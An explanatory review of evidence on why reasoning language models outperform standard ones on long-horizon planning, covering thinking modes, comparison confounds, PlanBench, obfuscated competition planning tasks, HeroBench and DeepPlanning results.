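# Why reasoning models outperform standard language models on long-horizon planning and multi-step technical tasks

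## Reasoning models, standard models and long-horizon tasks

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long deliberation before its answer. A standard model answers without one. The distinction became common after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Reasoning models now outperform standard models by wide margins on long-horizon tasks (those that take many steps), such as formal planning problems, multi-day itineraries, large programming jobs and engineering designs. The reason is harder to establish because the two kinds of model usually differ in more than deliberation.

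### Deliberation as text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. If the prompt is a sum and the reply opens with the first digit of the answer, the model has to calculate that digit in a single run. If the reply opens with intermediate steps instead, the result of each step becomes input to every later run.

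Chain-of-thought prompting takes advantage of this by asking the model to show its working. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the "think step by step" trick to a May 2022 paper and describes o1 as a specialised extension of it. The trick changes only the prompt, so the model needs no training in deliberation.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes the model itself. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and a training update makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts. Nobody has to write out the ideal reasoning, because the program checks only the final answer. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, describes traces in which the model corrects its mistakes,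 breaks hard steps into easier ones and drops an approach that is failing.

Hybrid models can answer with or without deliberating first, using the same weights. A setting called thinking mode uses text to turn the deliberation on or off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With thinking on, the model writes an opening marker, its trace, a closing marker and then the answer. With thinking off, the template that wraps the user's message supplies an empty trace that is already closed, and the model continues from there. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba taught the models this by fine-tuning them on examples with and without traces. The models also learned, without explicit training, to answer from an unfinished trace when the software cuts it short. Developers use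 this ability to set a thinking budget, which caps the length of the trace.

### From o1 to models that cannot switch it off

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Its reasoning model, o1, solved 74% with one attempt per problem. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning traces hidden and showed users a summary. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and described the stages of its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Qwen3 followed that spring, with thinking on by default.

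The industry moved unevenly in this direction. Microsoft's developer page *ReasoningEffort type* records that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models defaulted to medium reasoning and had no off setting, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning. Anthropic kept thinking off by default from Claude Opus 4.5 through Opus 4.8, according to its *Troubleshooting thinking*. It turned thinking on by default in Opus 5 and removed the off switch in Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 also has no off switch, and a request to disable thinking returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as unable to run without reasoning, while GPT-6.1 Terra and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna can.

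Anthropic's current models think adaptively, so their reasoning is not always on. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* explains that the model determines, for each request, whether to reason and for how long. It may answer an easy question without a reasoning trace.

### What makes a task hard

Three properties of a task tend to occur together: many steps, dependence between steps, and constraints that apply to many choices at once. Copying 500 prices out of a catalogue takes 500 steps, but an error on the fortieth leaves the other 499 intact. Keeping a running total of those prices takes just as many steps, but each total depends on the one before, so an error on the fortieth makes every later total wrong. Small error rates therefore compound over a long task when its steps depend on each other. A constraint on many choices at once, such as a spending limit on a whole basket of purchases, can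 make even a short task hard.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying those steps out. For an agent that books flights, the plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. Execution means doing this for every flight without misreading a fare or losing track of the best option so far. To study execution alone, they gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each five-letter word, then named words one after another and asked for the running sum. Because the model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (which words to look up), a wrong total is a failure of execution.

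Sinha and colleagues dispute the conclusion, which other researchers drew from failures on long puzzles, that reasoning models cannot really reason. They reply that the models in those tests followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong, which suggests that they had the plan but made mistakes in executing it. This argument is persuasive for puzzles with a known procedure. It applies less well to tasks where the right next step depends on the results of earlier ones, because those tasks require planning throughout.

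Constraints also come in two kinds, and *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks built around the difference. A local constraint can be checked against a single choice, such as a requirement that the hotel have three stars and a washing machine. A global constraint depends on many choices together. For example, a trip must stay within its total budget, its activities must not overlap, and the traveller must be able to get from each place to the next in time. In a shopping task, a more expensive item can be the better choice if it triggers a coupon that lowers the total. A plan has global consistency when its parts fit together and jointly meet every constraint, so a single overspend or scheduling clash makes the plan inconsistent.

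For example, suppose a designer must choose a battery, a set of motors and a frame for a drone that can weigh at most 1,000 g and must hover for at least 20 minutes. Each part has its own check: the battery must store at least 60 watt-hours, the motors must lift at least 2 kg, and the frame must bear 1.2 kg. Suppose also that hovering takes 200 watts per kilogram and that everything else on board weighs nothing. The motors weigh 300 g, and there are two batteries and two frames to choose from. All of these parts pass their checks.

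| Battery | Frame | Total mass | Hover power | Flight time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Wh, 450 g | aluminium, 320 g | 1,070 g | 214 W | 22.4 min | too heavy |
| 60 Wh, 340 g | aluminium, 320 g | 960 g | 192 W | 18.8 min | lands too soon |
| 80 Wh, 450 g | carbon, 220 g | 970 g | 194 W | 24.7 min | meets both limits |
| 60 Wh, 340 g | carbon, 220 g | 860 g | 172 W | 20.9 min | meets both limits |

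Every part in the first design passes on its own, but together they are 70 g over the mass limit. The obvious fix, the lighter battery, brings the mass within the limit but makes the flight time too short. Neither battery works with the aluminium frame, though you couldn't tell this from the frame's own specification. The designer has to track both mass and flight time, and reconsider a choice that looked settled. Trying every combination is easy with three parts, but ten parts with five options each give almost ten million combinations.

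The example also shows why failures are hard to diagnose. A model that adds 450, 300 and 320 and gets 970 will accept the first design, and so will a model that never adds them. Both produce the same finished design, although the first made an execution error and the second left a step out of its plan. Scores for finished plans therefore cannot show whether reasoning models do better because they plan better or because they make fewer execution errors.

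### Three comparisons and what they leave uncontrolled

Researchers measure the gap between reasoning and standard models in three ways. The most controlled is to run one hybrid model with thinking on and then off, which keeps size, training data and weights fixed but changes how much text the model writes. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the AIME 2024 problems with thinking on, at an average of 11,394 tokens per response, and 24% with thinking off, at 4,062 tokens. The responses were long even with thinking off, and when another model judged such responses from three sizes of Qwen3, it found reasoning in the visible answers of 92–100% of them.

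They also trained several versions of one base model. A hybrid version with thinking off scored 77% on a standard set of mathematics problems, while a version trained without reasoning traces scored 53%. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the off setting of released hybrids as a softened form of thinking. Most of the literature counts a hybrid with thinking off as a standard model, but it is an unusually good one, so the gap between the on and off settings probably understates how much deliberation adds.

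Other flaws have the opposite effect. With thinking disabled, Claude Opus 5 sometimes writes a tool call into its ordinary text, where, as Anthropic notes, the call never runs. In a long task with many tool calls, this would lower the score with thinking off for reasons unrelated to reasoning. The method of turning thinking off also affects scores. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of decisions about images and video, compared the official off setting with a thinking prompt with its trace cut to zero length. Neither condition produces any deliberation, yet several models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty trace.

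"Thinking on", like "thinking off", can refer to different settings. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test of teamwork under unequal information, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Testing only the capped setting would have shown about a quarter of the gain.

The second comparison is between a model before reasoning training and the same model after it. The usual pair is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which Sinha and colleagues call the "thinking version" of V3. However, DeepSeek derived both from a common base model, according to *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). To produce R1, the company added thousands of example deliberations, a round of reinforcement learning, a further round of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at helpfulness. The further round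 of fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, some of them unrelated to reasoning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Any of these steps could raise or lower a score. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, reasoning versions usually beat their standard counterparts, but those of the Ministral family did worse on almost every dataset. The researchers could not tell why, but possible causes included overfitting, too little reasoning training and post-training data that differed too much between the two versions.

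Hybrid models complicate the comparison between reasoning and standard models because they can deliberate even with thinking turned off. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with thinking off, and its accuracy on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and used words like "wait" far more often. Before this training, the model already reached 74% with thinking on, so much of the apparent improvement was existing deliberation leaking into its thinking-off answers. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) estimate that 42% to 79% of such gains depend on leakage, based on nine trained models.

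*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of training with and without reasoning traces. A large teacher model answered the same prompts with thinking on and off, and the researchers trained identical small models on either the reasoning traces or the plain answers. On open-ended mathematics, students with 14 billion parameters scored 75% after learning from traces and 54% after learning from plain answers. However, the traces were 5 to 20 times longer, so training and running the students that learned from them took more computation. When the researchers matched computation by using larger models for the plain answers, most of the advantage disappeared, although traces remained competitive on open-ended tasks from 7 billion parameters upward. The students imitated a teacher and had no reinforcement learning, so the result is better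 evidence about the format of training text than about how companies build their strongest models.

The third comparison is between one generation of models and the next, as when OpenAI compared GPT-4o with o1. It is the easiest to run but the least informative about causes, because size, data and other training may all have changed too. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1 within about a week of its preview release and had to guess how it worked. Their best guess was a modified GPT-4o with an extra phase of reinforcement learning and a new procedure for choosing among traces, which would be three changes at once. Results from Zhang and colleagues show how much the underlying model matters. Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking off completed 26.3% of their tasks without a fault, slightly more than the 24.9% completed by OpenAI's reasoning model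 o3.

Outside researchers cannot run the first comparison on models whose reasoning cannot be turned off, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They can lower the effort setting, which reduces the reasoning without removing it.

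## The gap on formal planning problems

Formal planning gives the cleanest measure of the gap between reasoning and standard models, because a program can check every step of a plan without human judgment. Since 2024, reasoning models have gone from solving toy problems to matching programs built for planning. It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from deliberation, since most studies compare one generation of models with the next.

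### How a formal planning problem works

A formal planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts, such as "the blue block is on the orange block". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with the general rules in one file and the particular task in another.

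Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, turned such problems into a test for language models. One of their domains, Blocksworld, has a robot hand that moves blocks one at a time between towers on a table. In one example, a blue block sits on an orange block, and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. Four actions achieve it:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
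|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | blue is on orange, nothing is on blue, the hand is empty | the hand holds blue, nothing is on orange |
| Put down blue | the hand holds blue | blue is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | orange is on the table, nothing is on orange, the hand is empty | the hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on blue | the hand holds orange, nothing is on blue | orange is on blue, the hand is empty |

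A validator is a program that runs the plan. It starts from the initial state, checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been met. A plan that began by picking up the orange block would fail at once, because the blue block is on top of it. There is no partial credit, so one illegal action invalidates a plan of several hundred.

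A valid plan can be longer than necessary. In another PlanBench example, GPT-4 used six actions when four would have been enough, and the plan still counted as a success. Finding the shortest plan is a separate and harder problem, known as optimal planning.

Computer scientists have written programs to solve these problems for decades. A classical planner such as Fast Downward reads the PDDL files and searches through the possible states, using estimates of the distance to the goal to decide which state to explore next.

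### PlanBench and the first o1 results

After PlanBench appeared, Valmeekam and colleagues tested new models on the same 600 Blocksworld problems. Each had three to five blocks and needed a plan of 2 to 16 steps. They also disguised these problems as "Mystery Blocksworld" by replacing the usual names with misleading words. Picking up a block becomes "attacking" an object, and a block on top of another "craves" it. The structure is unchanged, so a plan for one version translates word for word into a plan for the other. When o1 came out, they added a version with random strings for names, in case the Mystery wording had leaked into training data.

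These are the scores when the prompt contained no worked example:

| System | Type | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | standard | 35.5% | 0% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | standard | 54.8% | 0% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | standard | 59.3% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | standard | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 56.6% | 19.1% | – |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
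| Fast Downward | classical planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Standard and reasoning models differed most on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises ordinary Blocksworld problems by replacing familiar words with strange ones. No standard model reached 5% on it, even with a worked example. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the strange words back into blocks raised its score only to 10%. The reasoning model o1-mini solved fewer ordinary problems than Llama 3.1 405B, but it solved 115 of the disguised ones, while Llama solved 5.

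o1-preview's ability did not extend far. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%, and most of its successes needed fewer than 28 steps. It also did badly on 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote out a full plan, necessarily wrong, for the other 54. In one case it defended its plan on the grounds that a goal condition had been true at some point along the way.

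### Competition tasks and long plans

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all. Using new tasks reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. The domains include Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, elevator control, package delivery, planetary rovers, and making sandwiches for children with allergies.

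Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a search program and run it. A validator called VAL checked every plan. The researchers gave three classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They then repeated the whole test on obfuscated tasks, replacing every name with a random string.

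| System | Type | Ordinary tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reasoning | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The weakest reasoning model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, solved almost eight times as many ordinary tasks as the best standard model, GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5, another standard model, solved none of them.

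Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat Scorpion Maidu overall, but the results varied widely by domain. Gemini solved a combined 36 more tasks than the planner in two domains, sandwich-making and one about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. It solved a combined 31 fewer in the rover, elevator and Sokoban domains. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and in *SokoBench* (2026) reasoning models fail once solutions run beyond about 25 moves. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do best where the plan repeats a pattern of actions. The three classical planners also have different strengths, and choosing the best one for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did.

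Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for the elevator domain. If errors are independent, a model must get each step right about 99.65% of the time to have a 50% chance of writing 200 steps without an error. The standard models in PlanBench often failed on plans of 16 steps or fewer.

But a long plan can be easy to find. An elevator can carry its passengers one at a time, using about four actions for each, so a thousand-step plan may repeat the same routine 250 times. In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning traces often show it moving every block to the table and then building the goal towers, a method that always works and requires no search. The long plans are therefore strong evidence of reliable execution, but weaker evidence of skill in choosing between courses of action.

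*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, supports this reading. It tested whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans were short as well as valid. In the main Blocksworld tasks, each tower held at most one block that the goal mentioned, so the model could clear the towers independently. Gemini found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners had difficulty at about 25. However, the planners were a weak baseline because they had only 60 seconds per task.

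In the series that increased the number of goal blocks, the model solved about 58% of tasks, and only 21% optimally, although the abstract describes it as tracking the optimum with "near-perfect precision". When each tower held two goal blocks, so that the order of clearing mattered, the success rate stayed at about 58% but the share of optimal solutions fell to 10%. Valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. The model seems to have a good routine for separate towers but to use a wasteful one when the choices interact. Successful traces grew in proportion to plan length, at about 47 tokens per step, which fits working through one plan move by move better than comparing many alternatives.

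### What obfuscation tests

The names used in a planning problem make no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the problem's structure. A language model could instead use what it has read about blocks, trucks and elevators. If it only reproduced plans that resembled its training text, replacing those names with random ones should ruin its score.

Obfuscating the tasks ruined GPT-4.1's score. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini also wrote far longer traces for the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The extra reasoning apparently made up for much of the meaning that obfuscation removed, and some of the remaining failures may be due to the token limit.

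Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names more directly on a standard model, Qwen 2.5-72B. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names for actions and facts with meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. It never declined to answer, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold. Unfamiliar names therefore cause execution errors even when the required plan is the same. The model kept more than half of its score, probably because the problems were short, with none needing more than 12 steps. The sample is small, and the confidence intervals for 67.5% and 40% overlap slightly.

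*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the drops under obfuscation as confirmation that recent progress "rests on world-knowledge exploitation rather than symbolic search", which goes beyond the evidence. The fall from 245 solved tasks to 231 shows that names help with some tasks, but it doesn't explain the 231 still solved after obfuscation.

A better objection is that random names may not hide the domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces and found that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure. For example, a grid with objects that an agent can push but not pull is Sokoban, whatever the names are. The model consistently recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban, package delivery and a floor-painting domain, but never the other four. When it recognised a domain, it could use strategies it had already learned for it.

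Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in both groups of domains, falling from 104 to 97 in those it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not. If such recall explained its success, its score should have dropped much more in the unrecognised domains. Gemini did not need to recognise a domain to solve its tasks, though training on many similar problems may still have helped.

### Isolating deliberation

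None of these comparisons isolates the effect of deliberation, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 belong to different generations. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause of its large improvement. That is plausible, but they did not test the same model with thinking turned off.

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, come closest to a controlled test. Of 93 problems from five older competition domains, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model, solved 54 with thinking off and 59 with thinking on. Gemini 2 Flash solved 22, and its thinking version, a separate experimental variant, solved 33. Fast Downward solved 91.

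Claude's gain of five problems is far smaller than the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. One reason is that most of the problems were too easy or too hard to show a difference. Claude solved every elevator problem in both settings, but only one of the 19 problems about tidying a house. Four of the five extra solutions came from Blocksworld, where thinking raised its score from 16 of 20 to 20 of 20.

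The prompt probably also narrowed the gap, because it told every model to outline its reasoning and then justify each action in the plan. Claude therefore wrote out intermediate steps even with thinking off, much like the Qwen3 models whose visible answers contained reasoning.

Counting only solved problems also understates the improvement. In a domain about a robot bartender, Claude solved none of the 14 problems with thinking off and one with thinking on. But the average number of actions it completed before breaking a rule rose from 10.6 to 20.9, in plans of about 100 actions. Its average planning time rose from 29 seconds to 113.

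Other tests that compare a model with thinking on and off cover parts of planning rather than whole plans. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) gave Qwen3 14B four sub-tasks, including listing the actions available in a given state. Thinking mostly helped or made little difference. Even with thinking on, the model was better at listing all the available actions than at naming a valid next action towards the goal. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which also compares thinking on and off, argues that planning involves two distinct abilities.

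Prompting a model to deliberate has a less reliable effect. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) described 50 planning tasks in ordinary English and checked the answers against PDDL files hidden from the models. Chain-of-thought prompting and a similar strategy raised success by up to 20 percentage points in three of four models. No gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only 40 solvable tasks per condition, the study could easily have missed a real one. Success depended more on the model than on the prompting strategy.

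Results for newer models are harder to interpret. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran several models on four PlanBench sets without a planner. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 98% and GPT-5-mini 77%, but GPT-5.4 averaged only 28%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be that much worse at planning than a small model from an earlier release. The reasoning setting could explain its low score, since OpenAI had already turned reasoning off by default in GPT-5.1. The grading could also explain it, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer and may have rejected valid plans that differed from it.

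### The claim that language models cannot plan

The best-known sceptics are Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues at Arizona State University. They argue that standard language models produce plans by "approximate retrieval", assembling text that resembles plans from their training data without working out whether each action is possible. Their main evidence is the collapse on Mystery Blocksworld. They also found that the gains from chain-of-thought prompting did not carry over to larger problems, and that models were poor at finding errors in their own plans.

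In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, the model only proposes plans. A validator checks each plan, and the model tries again if the check fails. With models older than o1, this loop solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems.

The position has held up well for standard models, since GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of 360 competition tasks and none after they were obfuscated. Valmeekam and colleagues never fully extended it to reasoning models. They described o1 as an "approximate reasoner" and left open whether such models could plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved 231 obfuscated tasks, so most of the argument from renaming no longer holds. The argument from problem size is also weaker, because the successors of o1-preview write valid plans many times longer than the 28 steps at which it began to fail. Even so, *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based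 Planners* (2026) still calls the planning abilities of language models contested.

The objection that reasoning models offer no guarantees is still correct. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Reasoning models are neither. A validator can restore soundness by discarding invalid plans, which takes very little computation, but it cannot supply the plans a model fails to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition tasks. Even a planner that is complete in theory can fail when time and memory are limited, as Scorpion Maidu did on 126 of the tasks.

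A validator also can't check a model's claim that no plan exists, because there is no plan to run. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best configuration solved 78% of solvable tasks, but the models recognised unsolvable ones in fewer than 10% of episodes. Success fell to at most 40% when the models had to act step by step and one illegal action ended the attempt. Most failed attempts ended with an illegal action, and the models rarely checked the current state before acting.

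The other remaining objection is that reasoning models are expensive and slow. In the first o1 tests, 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds per ordinary Blocksworld problem, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer and got every answer right. Prices have changed since, but reasoning models still need much more hardware than planners do. The planners in the competition study ran on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

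In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model O1*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) report a case study in which other ways of using computation to produce an answer did as well as o1 at the same price. Some of o1's advantage over standard models may therefore come from the amount of computation it uses, whatever form that computation takes.

Classical planners need someone to write each problem in PDDL, but a language model can do this too. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into PDDL and pass it to a planner, its scores on the four PlanBench sets rose from 7–49% to 90–100%. Adding the planner made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which already scored about 98% on its own.

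## The gap on tasks whose choices depend on one another

Many of the long plans that reasoning models write for formal planning problems repeat one routine, so they test reliable execution more than choice. In two newer benchmarks, HeroBench and DeepPlanning, the choices depend on one another. In HeroBench, a model must decide which equipment will beat a monster and then write out every step of obtaining it. In DeepPlanning, it must plan a trip or fill a shopping cart within a budget, a timetable and coupon rules. Thinking raises most scores on both benchmarks, sometimes severalfold, but the gain varies greatly across models and kinds of task.

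### A HeroBench task from start to finish

*HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) sets its tasks in a simple role-playing game with 70 locations, 25 kinds of monster and 208 items. The prompt contains all the rules and data the task requires. The model has one attempt to write a program of game actions, such as moving, gathering, crafting and fighting, which a simulator then runs. The model gets no feedback along the way, so it cannot correct a mistake halfway through.

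To make a combat task, the researchers pick a monster and search for a minimal set of equipment that lets the hero win, so that the hero loses if any one item is missing. They then take some of those items away. The model has to work out what the hero lacks, craft it and win the fight. Other tasks only require the model to craft an item.

In one sample task, the hero must kill a monster called the Lich. The hero already wears one Dreadful Ring and has room for a second, which would add 20 health points and raise the earth and water attack bonuses by 11 percentage points. For each type of attack, the hero does damage equal to the base attack × (1 + bonus − the monster's resistance). With one ring, the water attack does 60 × (1 + 1.03 − 0.18) = 111 points of damage and the earth attack does 20 × (1 + 0.11 − 0.24) = 17.4. The hero strikes first in every turn.

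| | One ring | Two rings |
|---|---|---|
| Hero's damage per turn | 128.4 | 137.2 |
| Hits needed to kill the Lich (1,500 health) | 12 | 11 |
| Hero's health | 965 | 985 |
| Lich's damage per turn | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Lich's hits that the hero can survive | 9 | 10 |
| Outcome | the hero dies on the Lich's 10th hit | the hero wins with 1 health point left |

The hero needs both effects of the second ring. The Lich's tenth hit would be fatal without the extra health, and without the extra damage the hero would need a twelfth strike but die before making it.

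The recipe for the ring determines most of the remaining plan. The ring requires seven pieces of steel, four ogre eyes, three ogre skins and a jasper crystal. Each piece of steel takes three iron ore and five coal, so the hero must gather 21 ore and 35 coal. Four ogres supply enough eyes and skins, because each one drops both. The hero also has to smelt the steel at a forge, make the ring at a jeweller's workshop and put it on before the fight. One valid plan has 72 actions, 57 of them spent gathering. If the program gathers 34 coal instead of 35, the hero cannot make the seventh piece of steel or the ring.

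This task is small for the benchmark, whose nine main levels range from an average of 40 actions at the easiest to 663 at the hardest. Harder tasks also have more missing equipment, and the value of each item depends on what else the hero is wearing.

### What thinking changed in HeroBench

Anokhin and colleagues tested 25 models on 180 tasks. They counted the items missing from each high-level plan and, separately, execution mistakes such as gathering the wrong amount or going to the wrong location.

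| Model | Tasks solved | Missing items per task | Execution mistakes per task | Tasks with invalid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.0% | 3.32 | 2.59 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 3.9% | 3.52 | 2.69 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 1.7% | 3.62 | 6.44 | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 10.0% | 3.21 | 4.89 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 17.2% | 3.41 | 4.93 | 16.1% |
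| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 44.4% | 1.58 | 0.34 | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (standard) | 31.7% | 1.50 | 0.78 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 83.9% | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 91.7% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.8% |

All three hybrid models did better with thinking on. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 27 percentage points while writing about ten times as much text, an average of 16,397 tokens instead of 1,578. The two Qwen3 models still failed at least 90% of the tasks with thinking on, but they solved more of the easy tasks in ten attempts with thinking than in 200 attempts without it.

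GPT-4.1, a standard model, beat nine reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 (21.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.1%). The paper's statement that reasoning models "consistently outperform standard models" is true when each hybrid model is compared with thinking on and off, but false across all the models tested. The prompt may have helped GPT-4.1, since it included instructions for every model to think and to "calculate everything". GPT-4.1's answers were more than twice as long as Claude's with thinking off, so it probably wrote out more of its working.

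For Claude Sonnet 4, thinking cut execution mistakes by 93% and missing items by 54%. Both averages exclude tasks where the model's code was invalid, nearly one in six with thinking off, so the two settings are averaged over somewhat different tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote valid programs for more tasks with thinking on, and the additional tasks may have been harder, which could explain why it appears to make slightly more errors in that setting.

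Claude shows the same pattern when failures are counted as a share of all 180 tasks. When thinking was turned on, failures involving the wrong equipment fell from 61% of tasks to 46%, while failures involving execution mistakes fell from 64% to 26%. Claude almost never failed through its choice of equipment alone with thinking off, but equipment was the only fault in 24% of tasks with thinking on.

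GPT-4.1 left out about as many items as Claude Sonnet 4 did with thinking on, but it made more than twice as many execution mistakes. Claude's higher success rate therefore seems to come mostly from carrying out plans more accurately. This difference doesn't show in their partial-progress scores, which were 73.7 for GPT-4.1 and 73.8 for Claude.

Anokhin and colleagues conclude that high-level planning is the main bottleneck for the best models. Their error categories don't quite establish that, because choosing equipment also takes careful reading and arithmetic. In the Lich task, the prompt states that the hero's statistics already include bonuses from equipped gear. A model that misses this and adds the first ring's bonuses again will calculate 137.2 damage and 985 health, and conclude that the hero can already win. Its plan will leave out the second ring, and the analysis will count this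 as a high-level error, even though the model compared the right quantities and only got their values wrong.

The strongest models score close to the maximum on the main tasks, so the researchers created harder versions of the most difficult level. In one version, the hero starts with no crafting skill and must build it by practising on simpler materials. Grok-4's success rate fell from 80% to 65%, GPT-5's from 55% to 15% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 10% to zero. When the researchers added decoy items that look useful but require an ingredient the hero can't obtain, Grok-4 stayed at 65% and GPT-5 scored 20%. Every score at this level is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each version has only 20 tasks, so GPT-5's apparent improvement with the decoys would be a difference of one task. GPT-5 and Grok-4 both date from the summer of 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

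### Itineraries and carts in DeepPlanning

HeroBench puts every fact into the prompt, whereas DeepPlanning, by Zhang and colleagues, requires the model to look facts up. For travel tasks, the model has nine tools for searching a database of trains, hotels, attractions and so on, which averages 7,708 records per task. For shopping tasks, it has 15 tools and about 171 records. The model can make up to 400 tool calls before it submits its plan. There are 120 travel tasks, each in both Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English.

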